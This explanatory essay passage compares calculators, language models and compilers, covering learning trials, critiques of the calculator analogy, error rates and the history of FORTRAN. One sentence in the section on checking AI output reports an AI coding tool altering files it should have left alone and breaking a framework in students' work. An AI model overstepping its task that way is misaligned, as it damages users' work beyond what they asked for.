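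Gardiner's account is one person's impression, and British schools changed in other ways in those years. But he was looking at strong students and how they set out an argument, which the meta-analyses hardly measured, so averages from arithmetic tests are not a good reason to dismiss his account.

Other arguments against calculators are weaker. California's draft framework cited an international test of eighth-graders in the 1990s. In three of the five top-scoring countries, Belgium, Korea and Japan, most pupils rarely or never used calculators in mathematics lessons, while in 10 of 11 countries below the average most used them several times a week or more. The framework acknowledged that this proves nothing, because those countries differ in many other ways. The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes a 2008 warning from America's National Mathematics Advisory Panel that fluency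 will suffer "to the degree that calculators impede the development of automaticity". That is hard to dispute, because automaticity, the ability to recall facts without effort, is a large part of fluency. The trials tried to find out whether calculators do impede it.

Wang, who wanted strict limits on calculators in elementary school, cited a 1986 national assessment of American 17-year-olds. Only 6.4 percent could solve problems like finding the total repayment on $850 borrowed for a year at 12 percent simple interest ($850 × 1.12 = $952). Wang argued that a calculator would not have helped the students who failed, and he was right, because they didn't know what to multiply. But that also makes it unlikely that calculators caused the failure, so the example supports his opponents as much as it supports him.

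None of these studies followed pupils long enough to show what they could do as adults, and even the Australian project lasted only three years. The finding that pupils kept their arithmetic skills is therefore well supported for children who also learned arithmetic by hand, over periods of weeks to a few years. There is little more than anecdote about the arithmetic skills of a population that has had access to calculators for half a century.

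### What left the syllabus

Calculation with logarithm tables was the first topic to be dropped. The Scottish committee said in 1977 that there was "now no point" in teaching it, although logarithms themselves remained an important idea in mathematics. It expected tables of sines and cosines to disappear too, and thought pupils could learn to read one later in the unlikely event that they needed to.

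Schools also stopped teaching pupils to find square roots on paper. To find the square root of 1,521 by the old method, a pupil splits the number into 15 and 21. The largest square below 15 is 9, so the first digit of the root is 3. That leaves 6, and bringing down the 21 makes 621. The pupil then doubles the 3 to get 6 and looks for a digit to write after the 6 so that the resulting number, multiplied by the same digit, gives 621. Since 69 × 9 = 621, the digit is 9 and the root is 39. Few pupils who learned this method could have explained why it works, and the committee's ideal school calculator had a square root key.

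Multiplication tables, mental arithmetic and simple written methods survived, at least as teaching aims. Even Dessart, DeRidder and Ellington, who wanted calculators in all mathematics teaching, would have scolded a pupil for using one to find 3 × 4. They wanted pupils to work out 27 × 340 with pencil and paper, and to use a calculator for 2.7568 × 345.8972 only after estimating the answer as 3 × 300 = 900.

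In the National Academies' *International Practices in K-12 Mathematics Education* (2026), the mathematics educator Junaid Mubeen complains that curricula around the world still have pupils memorize formulas and procedures as if calculators and later tools did not exist. If he is right, pupils may have kept their arithmetic skills largely because schools went on making them practice, which is also a reason to be cautious about using the calculator as a precedent for AI.

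Teachers also had unusual influence over calculators. Texas Instruments won the school market by working with teachers and textbook companies, and found that they didn't want its calculators to improve too quickly. Its TI-84 Plus graphing calculator came out in 2004 and has barely changed since. Pupils may take it into exams because, unlike a phone, it can't connect to the internet or AI.

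## Language models compared with calculators

A language model can take over all three stages of a task, as it did with the restaurant bill. Voinea and colleagues worry that this lets pupils skip the thinking an exercise is meant to teach.

### The same school task with each tool

Suppose a class has grown ten bean plants, five with fertilizer and five without, and each pupil has to write a paragraph on whether the fertilizer worked. These are the heights in centimeters:

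- with fertilizer: 14, 16, 15, 17, 3
- without fertilizer: 12, 13, 12, 14, 13

The 3 belongs to a plant that someone knocked off the windowsill. At the input stage, a pupil chooses to compare averages and decides whether to count the broken plant. The transformation is the arithmetic, which gives averages of 13.0 and 12.8 with the broken plant and 15.5 and 12.8 without it. At the output stage, the pupil decides whether a difference of 2.7 centimeters between so few plants means much, and explains the conclusion in words.

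A calculator will divide 65 by 5 or 62 by 4, whichever the pupil enters, but the pupil has to do everything else. A pupil using a language model can paste in the heights and the teacher's question and get back a finished paragraph. The paragraph may be good, and may even include a note that the 3 looks odd. But only the people in the classroom know about the windowsill, and a pupil who hasn't looked at the numbers has no reason to mention it. The answer could be that the fertilizer made almost no difference, with correct arithmetic and nothing that looks wrong.

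Voinea and colleagues see three differences between the tools: a language model covers more of the task, its output looks complete, and its answers are less certain. A calculator's "13" doesn't answer the teacher's question until someone puts it in a sentence, while the model's paragraph seems ready to hand in. Someone who enters the right numbers into a calculator can rely on the result, but a clear request to a language model can still produce a wrong answer, so the user has more to check.

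Answers that look complete are a particular concern because people tend to think they understand things better than they do. In psychological studies, people who could easily look something up, or who had solved a problem with a device, sometimes mistook that help for their own knowledge. Language models could make this mistake more common because they give fluent explanations on request.

Voinea and colleagues still think much of the analogy holds. With either tool, what pupils learn depends more on how they use it than on how it works, and they learn only if they do some of the work themselves. Schools with good teaching got the most from calculators, and the same will probably be true of language models. Schools with less time and training are more likely to use them just to get work done faster.

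Voinea and colleagues compare two ways to set an essay. In one, the teacher asks for 1,500 words, gives no guidance about AI and grades structure and fluency, so a lightly edited AI essay can score well. In the other, students may use a language model only to explore ideas. They write down how it influenced their plan, check at least one of its claims, and discuss the essay after handing it in. Voinea and colleagues did not test this proposal. The discussion is the hardest part to fake, but much of the proposal relies on students keeping to a rule that they can easily break at home.

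### Is writing closer to thinking than long division?

The computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2025), in *LLMs are not calculators*, calls the comparison "dangerously misguided". He argues that people who couldn't multiply large numbers managed perfectly well, and that in England, where he grew up, many were proud of being bad at mathematics. Estimating was more useful, but calculators never took over that separate skill. Jackson considers writing more important than these skills. If people form their ideas by putting them into words, as some claim, a generation that leaves its writing to AI may become worse at thinking.

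Jackson concedes that the critics of calculators may have been right, and that losing any basic skill could have effects nobody foresees. He also thinks that language models could help students who have good ideas but trouble writing them down, for example because of dyslexia.

The argument depends on how closely writing and thinking are connected, which probably varies with the task. In the bean plant paragraph, most of the thinking is about the broken plant, and a pupil could do it before writing a word. An essay whose author doesn't yet know what to conclude supports Jackson better. Even then, the author may not need to start from a blank page. Voinea and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues in which students who revised AI drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote entirely on their own.

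The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, lists five differences:

1. A calculator gives one correct answer to 888 ÷ 8. It doesn't make things up or try to persuade anyone.
2. Calculators didn't depend on badly paid workers who screened traumatic material, or on vast new power plants.
3. They never offered to make people's everyday decisions for them.
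4. They have no social or linguistic bias, whereas language models favor mainstream English and often reword or mislabel other varieties.
5. They do one kind of work, while people use language models as editors, programmers, therapists and even boyfriends.

The second difference is a reason to object to how companies build AI, but it doesn't affect whether pupils will keep their skills. The fourth difference matters in school when a pupil asks a model to improve a text and gets back someone else's English. Rodriguez Louro also writes that calculators didn't challenge people's ability to think critically. But in the 1970s, according to Voinea and colleagues, some people feared that pupils would lose a kind of understanding that comes only from working through mathematical problems. Jackson has a very similar fear about writing.

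Guest's categories of enhancement, replacement and displacement offer a more general test because they describe how a tool relates to a particular user. The same calculator can belong in different categories for different users. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using it, but a child who can't yet add may use it to avoid learning how.

This is a useful test, but Guest applies it less carefully to language models. Guest calls their relationship to essay writing displacement, because the user contributes only a request. That fairly describes someone who asks for an essay and hands it in. Someone who has written an essay and asks for the best objections to it has a different relationship with the same program, and by Guest's own method that relationship should get a separate label. The calculator example is also less clear than it looks, because early calculator use did not hold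 children back in the Australian project.

The best reply to all three critics is that people said much the same about earlier tools. Westerners in Japan looked down on shopkeepers who needed a soroban, and teachers in 1975 imagined children helpless when their calculator's battery ran out. Each time, the critics thought the tool threatened thinking, but later generations came to see the lost skill as only a technique. People may easily mistake a skill they worked hard to learn for thinking, so the feeling that writing is different from these earlier skills is weak evidence of a real difference.

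That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but the history is less uniform than the reply requires. Voinea and colleagues write that the abacus, logarithm tables and slide rules all provoked fears of deskilling. The Scottish committee of 1977, however, thought tables and slide rules had never alarmed teachers the way calculators did. The fears about calculators may also have proved wrong partly because schools kept teaching arithmetic by hand.

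The popular claim that nobody forgot math because of calculators goes further than the evidence. In *Nobody Forgot Math With Calculators* (2026), Steve Jones, who blogs about databases as way0utwest, describes an email that made nearly the same claim to argue that the panic about AI is overblown. Jones, who took several years of calculus, answered that he hadn't forgotten math but had become worse at it. Every fall he struggles with calculations like 16 ÷ 7 when he scores volleyball players. He suspects that people without those years of practice are worse off.

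### How often the answers are wrong

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. At 95 percent per step the chance falls to 36 percent, and at 99.9 percent it rises to 98 percent. This calculation is unnecessary for a pocket calculator, because its own error rate is practically zero and almost all the mistakes come from the person pressing the keys.

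The 82 percent figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is a strong assumption. A model that misreads the question may get many steps wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, the same number of them spoils fewer tasks, and more than 82 percent of tasks come out entirely right. A model can also correct itself. If it catches half its errors, its effective accuracy at each step is 99.5 percent, and its chance of getting the whole task right rises to about 90 percent. The 82 percent figure therefore illustrates how quickly errors add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular model.

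It also matters whether a model gives a wrong answer or admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, measures this with a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining. The name is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each give 6 wrong answers to 100 questions. The first answers 90 correctly and declines 4, so its hallucination rate is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The second answers only 40 correctly and declines 54, so its rate is 6 out of 60, or 10 percent.

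Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), both at maximum effort. Google's models guessed much less, with 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A calculator asked to divide 5 by 0 displays an error message. Gemini 4 Argon does something fairly similar on questions of fact, since it nearly always declines when it can't give the right answer. More than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures look like ordinary answers, so the user needs some other way to spot them.

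### When checking costs less than doing

Delegation saves time if asking, checking and rewriting bad results take less time on average than doing the task by hand. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write and 15 to check, and the user has to rewrite one AI report in five by hand. The average time is 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, less than half the original 60. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62, and writing the report by hand is faster. Both calculations assume that the check catches every bad report.

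For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a person might try dividing by each prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. Jackson discusses this contrast, a central idea in computer science, and agrees that some AI output is also easier to check than to produce. For example, a programmer can test code, and a reader can look up a citation.

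Jackson sees two problems in practice. Many people don't check a model's answers, especially when a deadline is close, and it is hard to notice when an answer is bad because of what it leaves out. For example, students in Jackson's software class insisted that a programming framework lacked certain features, although they could have found them with a quick search of its documentation. In one assignment, almost 80 percent of the class seem to have used an AI coding tool that Jackson had warned them against. The tool altered files it should have left alone and broke the framework, apparently without the students noticing.

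Jackson also asked GPT 5.1 whether adding a phone number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the book as it was before. It doesn't if the number was already there, because the second step deletes the original entry. In one run the model missed this case. A reader could have checked every sentence in that answer and still not learned about the exception.

The bean plants are a similar case. A pupil can check the averages in a minute, but to judge the paragraph, the pupil has to go back to the heights, notice the 3 and remember the windowsill, which is most of the work the teacher set. Someone who has never done this kind of work may not know what to look for. The effort of checking therefore depends partly on skill, and so on whether people who work with AI still acquire it.

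### What people could do afterwards without AI

Several trials have tested this directly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best known, which followed nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey through four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had an open chatbot that ran on GPT-4, some had a guarded tutor, and some had only their notes and textbook. The guarded tutor used the same model as the chatbot, but with the teachers' solutions, notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer.

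During practice, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48 percent higher than pupils without AI, and those with the guarded tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the open-chatbot pupils scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the guarded-tutor pupils did about the same. The drop was only about 5 points out of 100, because the exam was hard and pupils without AI averaged 32, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Pupils who had used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less.

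The pupils' most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" The researchers sent this message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems and got a correct answer only 51 percent of the time. Wrong answers don't seem to have been the main cause of the harm, so it may persist even though models have since become far better at school mathematics. Pupils did worse in practice on problems that the chatbot often got wrong, but its reasoning errors had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils relied on the chatbot and missed the practice.

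A newer set of experiments supports this explanation, because the AI used in them had the right answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited American adults online for short sessions with fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half could ask GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

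In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these problems, and people who hadn't used it solved 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the early problems, and AI users who couldn't do fractions passed that test with the AI's help. In the second experiment, which had 585 people after exclusions, the researchers screened participants with a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71 percent and the others 77 percent. Most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have stopped trying.

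*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for handling several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reports in its own summary of the trial that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

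The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who left all the coding to AI averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent and were nearly as fast as the first group. Two who had AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 percent. These groups are much too small to rank the methods, and the quiz came only minutes after the task.

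Meta-analyses report much more positive results. Voinea and colleagues summarize four from 2025 that generally found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, and moderate gains in motivation and reasoning. Another, *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, combined 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average effect size of 0.61. The effect was 0.86 for students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.28 for those who weren't. Voinea and colleagues warn that most of the studies behind the four reviews lasted only weeks and didn't test students again later. The studies also measured learning in very different ways.

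*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) used stricter criteria, including only randomized trials that compared students with and without AI and ended with a test taken without it. The 14 trials had an average effect size of 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They included the Turkish trial and an eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, where teachers used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of the weekly mathematics lessons and pupils gained 0.26. An average of 0.19 is a respectable gain for a teaching method, but less than a third of 0.61. The reviews also cover different studies and abilities, so testing without AI can't explain the whole gap.

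Contractor and Reyes also ran a trial. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students in the AI group could use ChatGPT as they liked, and about 70 percent did. On a test right afterwards, without AI, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56 percent. More students in the AI group broke the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On another test a week later, nobody broke the rules, and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI made no difference.

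This trial probably went better than the Turkish one partly because AI did not shorten the time students spent on the task. Both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes, and the AI group spent more of that time reading and searching. At home, students can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines ordinary coursework, where students chose their own study time. It compares mathematics problems that AI can easily do with problems it cannot easily do. Over eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the odds of a correct answer in supervised tests fell by 25 percent on the problems AI can easily do, relative to the others. That is equivalent to a fall from 60 percent of students answering a question correctly to about 53 percent. The study is observational, so something else may have changed for those problems, and the confidence interval for the fall in odds is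 wide, from 2 to 44 percent.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 people wrote programs with or without AI and then took a quiz on them. Those without AI scored 53 percent and those with AI scored 41 percent, and the gap was the same when they were tested again 48 hours later. Twelve of the 29 AI users couldn't recall any of their code, compared with one of the 26 others. But the AI users had spent only about half as long on one of the tasks, and remembering a program is different from being able to write a new one.

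*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 students in a university course on mathematical proof. About half, chosen at random, got AI help one exam earlier than the rest. Their homework scores rose by 2.56 points, but they did no better on the next exam, which they took without AI. Later, when everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored about 3 points lower on the following exam. This may be because struggling students asked for more help, although the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Use of a second tool, which commented only on proofs that students had already attempted, was not linked to lower scores.

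### How the results compare with those for calculators

The table shows how people who had used AI did on tests without it, compared with people who had not. Differences are given as effect sizes where the studies allow it.

| Trial | Who | Test without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | High school pupils | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | High school pupils | Same session | −0.01 |
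| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Adults online | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Anthropic's summary of Shen and Tamkin | Programmers | Minutes later | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Immediately | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | One week later | +0.21 |
| Chen and colleagues | Undergraduates | Next exam | None detected |

Pupils who learned with calculators and took tests without them showed very little gain and no loss on average. The results for language models vary much more. This makes sense because a language model, unlike a calculator, can explain the subject, which helps people learn, and can also do the entire exercise, which leaves them nothing to practice.

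Which of these happens depends on the user, but teachers and designers can influence it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, for example with hints or written advice. In four of them, the steered learners scored higher on later tests than those left to themselves. This is better evidence than the comparisons between people who chose their own methods. The result also matches the finding that calculators helped most in lessons designed around them, although in Turkey the guarded tutor prevented the loss but produced no gain.

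In both sets of studies, the people most at risk were still learning to do what the tool could do for them. The worst results for calculators came from average fourth-graders and from pupils who struggled with multiplication. In the AI trials, the Turkish pupils and the programmers new to Trio were in the same position. Adults who use AI for something they already do well are more like the adults with calculators in Guest's example, and the AI trials provide little evidence about them. Neither the AI trials nor the calculator trials show what happens over years. But in most of the calculator trials, pupils also kept up their written arithmetic for weeks or months, while several of the AI trials offered help during the only practice people got.

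Test conditions matter for both calculators and language models because a test taken with a tool measures what the person and the tool can do together. With calculators this was often reasonable, since examiners could allow them and still tell who understood the problem. Allowing a language model can make that harder to tell. In the Middlebury trial, students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays than the control group, with an effect size of 1.50. A week later they wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, and graders rated it slightly below the control group's.

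## Compilers and the move away from machine code

Hardly anyone asks programmers to work without a compiler, although schools test what pupils can do without a calculator or a language model. Since the late 1950s, most programmers have written in languages that computers cannot run directly, and compilers have translated their programs into machine code. Programmers once did this translation themselves, and many doubted that a machine could ever do it well.

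### Programming by hand

A computer's processor runs machine code, which consists of numbers. On the IBM 704, a scientific computer that IBM announced in 1954, the code for fetching a number from memory was 0500 and the code for adding another number to it was 0300. Each instruction also contained the number's address in memory. Assembly language gives these instructions short names, such as CLA and FAD, but the programmer still writes roughly one line per instruction. Almost all programming before 1954 was done in machine code or assembly language, according to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* by John Backus, who led the IBM team that did most to change this.

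Early hardware made programming in machine code harder. Many computers had no floating-point hardware, the circuits that keep track of the decimal point. Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, describes programmers working out in advance how large every number could become, much as slide rule users had to. Programmers whose machines used a rotating drum for memory had to place each instruction so that it would pass the reading head just when the machine needed it. Backus recalls in *Programming in America in the 1950s* that one IBM machine of the late 1940s, which read its data from loops of paper tape, once produced an error that kept appearing and disappearing. Someone had glued the tape with a twist in it, so the machine read each number backwards on every second turn.

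A program written for one type of computer was useless on another. By 1955 the world had roughly 200 computers of more than a hundred types, according to *When Technology Became Language* (Nofre, Priestley and Alberts, 2014).

### The first compilers

Programmers in the 1940s copied useful routines out of each other's notebooks. Each routine started at line 0, so anyone who put one in the middle of a program had to add the same amount to every address in the routine. In *Keynote Address* (1978), Grace Hopper, who worked for the company that built the UNIVAC, remembered programmers as "lousy adders" and lousy copyists, who turned Bs into 13s. She pointed out that the computer was good at both adding and copying.

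Between October 1951 and May 1952, Hopper wrote a program called A-0. The user supplied a list of "call words", each with details of the numbers to use. A-0 fetched the matching routines from a library, corrected their addresses and joined them into one program. Hopper called it a compiler because it compiled routines from a library.

Jumping ahead in a program was difficult because A-0 had not yet placed the later operation in memory. If operation 17 had to jump to operation 28, Hopper had A-0 send the jump to a reserved spot at the end of memory. When A-0 reached operation 28, it put a second jump at that spot, leading to operation 28. She said the idea came from basketball, where she used to pass the ball to a teammate, run ahead and get it back.

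Other systems were interpreters, which carry out each statement as they reach it without producing a complete translated program. Backus had designed one called Speedcoding, which made the IBM 701, the 704's predecessor, behave like a different computer that was easier to program. By January 1954, Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT had a running system that accepted algebraic formulas. Backus considered it the first working algebraic compiler, though some historians say a British system of 1952 was the first.

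People called all of this "automatic programming", and by 1954 the name had a poor reputation. One reason was that the early systems made computers run five to ten times slower, at a time when computers were very expensive. Another was that enthusiasts described some systems as if they had almost human understanding, and buyers then found clumsy programs full of exceptions.

The 704 made the speed problem worse. Older machines spent most of their time on floating-point arithmetic, which hid a lot of waste elsewhere. Suppose a calculation takes 90 seconds of arithmetic and 5 seconds of bookkeeping, such as working out addresses. If an automatic system takes 15 seconds for the bookkeeping, the total rises from 95 to 105 seconds, which few people would mind. The 704's floating-point hardware did this arithmetic about ten times faster. With 9 seconds of arithmetic, the totals are 14 and 24 seconds,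 so the automatic program takes 71 percent longer.

### What FORTRAN had to do

Backus proposed the FORTRAN project to IBM in late 1953, mainly to save money. A computer center's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and they used a quarter to half of the computer's time to find mistakes in programs. Backus wanted scientists and engineers to write programs in what is now called a high-level language, using notation close to ordinary formulas. A compiler would translate what they wrote, the source program, into a machine-code version, the object program.

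The team thought designing the language was the easy part. They worried that users would reject the whole system if the first object programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. They promised customers a compiler in about six months, and kept repeating that estimate until they released it in April 1957. The compiler took two and a half years and 18 man-years of work, and contained about 25,000 instructions.

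A short loop shows what those instructions did. This one adds two lists of 100 numbers, A and B, and stores the results in a third list, C:

```
      DIMENSION A(100), B(100), C(100)
      DO 5 I = 1, 100
    5 C(I) = A(I) + B(I)
```

The first line reserves space for the lists. The second makes the computer repeat everything down to statement 5, with I equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 100. The details below come mainly from *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, the 1957 paper by Backus, Beeber and colleagues. The addresses are invented.

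In parsing, the compiler first reads and classifies each statement. It recognizes statement 5 as a formula and breaks it into three steps: fetch A(I), add B(I), and store the result in C(I). If the formula were A(I) + B(I) * D, the compiler would make sure the multiplication came first by, in effect, adding the parentheses that people leave out, giving A(I) + (B(I) * D).

The compiler now has to calculate the address of A(I). FORTRAN stored lists backwards, so if A(1) is at address 1999, A(2) is at 1998 and A(I) is at 2000 − I. If B and C follow directly, B(I) is at 1900 − I and C(I) is at 1800 − I. The 704 had index registers, small stores whose contents the machine subtracted from the address in an instruction, so one register holding I is enough for all three lists. The compiler adds instructions to set this register to 1, increase it by 1 after each round, and stop after 100 rounds.

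The saving is larger for a table with rows and columns. If a table has 20 rows and the computer stores it column by column, the entry in row I and column J is (I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1) places from the first. A simple compiler would have the machine do that multiplication every time. A good programmer would notice that the same row in the next column is always 20 places further on, and just add 20. The FORTRAN compiler did the same wherever a DO statement controlled the subscripts.

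**Index registers.** The earlier stages of the compiler produced code for a machine with as many index registers as the program could use, but the 704 had only three. The compiler estimated how often each part of the program would run by simulating the program, using random numbers to choose each branch. It then assigned the registers, starting with the parts that ran most often. When a program needed a fourth value, the compiler checked the code ahead to choose which register to reuse, and where possible it put the extra loading and storing in parts that seldom ran. The loop above needs only one register, so no register has to be reused.

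**Output.** Finally, the compiler turns everything into numeric instructions. Written in assembly language, the result is roughly this:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| LXD ONE, 1 | Put 1 in index register 1 |
| CLA 2000, 1 | Fetch A(I) |
| FAD 1900, 1 | Add B(I) |
| STO 1800, 1 | Store the sum as C(I) |
| TXI NEXT, 1, 1 | Add 1 to the register |
| TXL CLA, 1, 100 | If the register holds 100 or less, go back to the CLA line |

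The machine runs the first instruction once and the other five instructions 100 times each, for a total of 501 steps. A good programmer could hardly have done better by hand.

The compiler rearranged larger programs so much that it surprised its own developers. The same DO statement could produce no instructions in one program and several scattered groups of them in another. Such changes are acceptable as long as the translation is meaning-preserving, which means that the object program does what the rules of the language say the source program does. For example, if a formula contained B/2 twice, the compiled program calculated it once and reused the result. *A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler* (Allen, 1982) traces many of the techniques in later compilers back to this one.

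The compiler took over part of the transformation stage. The user still had to choose the method of calculation and judge the results, but no longer had to plan addresses and registers.

### Was there a priesthood?

Backus's best-known explanation for programmers' resistance to moving away from machine code is that they were protecting their status. Many of them, he wrote, saw themselves as a priesthood "guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They accepted simple aids that spared them drudgery, but met plans to open programming to outsiders with "hostility and derision".

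Histories of programming often repeat this claim, which rests largely on what Backus remembered two decades later. He knew such memories could be unreliable. For years he had told people that a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's system gave his team the idea of using algebra. Then he saw a copy of his letter asking for the demonstration, dated 21 May 1954, which showed that FORTRAN was already under way.

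He does quote one piece of evidence from the time. At a symposium in May 1954, J. H. Brown and John Carr reported that many professional users strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers, because they thought programming could not be "turned over to the uninitiated". His other main example, the neglect of Laning and Zierler's system, is weaker. He blames the priesthood, but the system ran on only one computer and made it about ten times slower. In the same essay, he says that an elegant system for the ILLIAC computer stayed obscure because only ILLIAC's users could run it.

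Hopper's account partly supports Backus's. She remembered an "Establishment" that insisted on writing programs in octal, the base-8 notation for machine code, and told her that computers could do only arithmetic. When she presented A-0 in Pittsburgh in May 1952, she took 200 copies of her paper and carried about 100 home. But this is also a recollection, given in 1978 by someone who had spent years selling compilers. Much of the resistance she describes came from managers who controlled budgets. In January 1955, her group proposed a compiler for business programs written in English words. To show how easily it could work, they also ran a small program in French and one in German. The managers decided that an American computer could not understand French or German, and the group spent four months calming them down.

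Other people wanted easier programming from the start. Nofre and colleagues describe computing managers in the mid-1950s who were short of programmers, ran several incompatible machines, and wanted a notation that anyone could learn quickly. Carr was one of these managers. General Motors staff were commenting on the plans for FORTRAN by March 1955.

The early systems had given people good reasons for their skepticism. Much less evidence supports the claim that programmers were mainly guarding their craft.

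### Four hours instead of three days

The 1957 paper describes one job. A programmer took a one-day course in FORTRAN, spent some more time with the manual, and then wrote the program in four hours, using 47 statements. The 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong. The programmer studied them, found the mistake in one of the FORTRAN statements, corrected it and recompiled. The program then worked. The programmer estimated that writing it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time to find the mistakes, and that the handwritten program would not have run appreciably faster.

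Backus and colleagues warned that a single case is seldom a good measure, particularly when the people who built the system choose it. The three days were also only an estimate, since nobody wrote the program by hand. The job suited FORTRAN unusually well, producing about 21 instructions per statement. The other early programs in the paper produced between 4 and 20, and a year later Backus's *Automatic Programming* gave an average of 7. The program also compiled quickly. Backus and Heising's *FORTRAN* put the compiler's usual speed at about 100 instructions a minute after the first minute, so 1,000 instructions would normally have taken about 11 minutes.

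The example does show that someone with a day's training could write a sizable working program and find a mistake in it without looking at the machine code. Finding mistakes this way matters more for the history of the skill, because if users had needed to read the machine code whenever something went wrong, they would still have had to learn it.

It also gives a rough idea of whether the compiler saved more work than it took to build. At 250 working days a year, 18 man-years is 4,500 days. If each job saved two and a half days, as this one supposedly did, the compiler would have saved that much work after 1,800 jobs. About 60 computer centers could use it by 1958, so that is about 30 jobs each.

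### How users came to trust the compiler

At first, FORTRAN users read the object programs, the machine code that the compiler produced. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at the General Motors research laboratories, told a conference in 1978 that it was "great sport" to look through the object program and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity" (*Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*). Backus and Heising write that users in general inspected the object programs, found them acceptable and slowly began to use FORTRAN more.

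Ryckman remembered that the compiler made many translation errors and that its error messages were hard to understand. A missing parenthesis, for instance, produced a message about a "nonzero level reduction". Throughout the summer of 1957, users reported faults to IBM by telegram, mail and telephone. The team traced each one and sent correction cards to every computer center, so one user's discovery could fix an error for everyone, as it could with a logarithm table.

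Users could also check results without reading machine code, by adding PRINT statements to a program and comparing the intermediate values with ones they had worked out by hand. This tested the compiler and the programmer's formulas together.

General Motors found that programming in FORTRAN took between a fifth and a tenth of the effort of assembly language, not counting the time needed to analyze the problem. The total cost of a typical job, including computer time, fell by a factor of only two and a half. These figures are more useful than the four-hour example because they cover many programs and come from a customer, though Ryckman doesn't explain how the company arrived at them. By the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, FORTRAN programs made up 40 percent of the work on the company's 704.

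Other centers adopted FORTRAN nearly as fast. In April 1958 IBM surveyed 26 of them and found that over half used it for more than half of their problems, and almost all used it for something. Backus also reported that the compiler was producing more than half of the instructions written for the 66 machines equipped to use it. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs for customers, found that a working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. Most of these numbers come from IBM, which made the compiler, but they agree reasonably well with Ryckman's.

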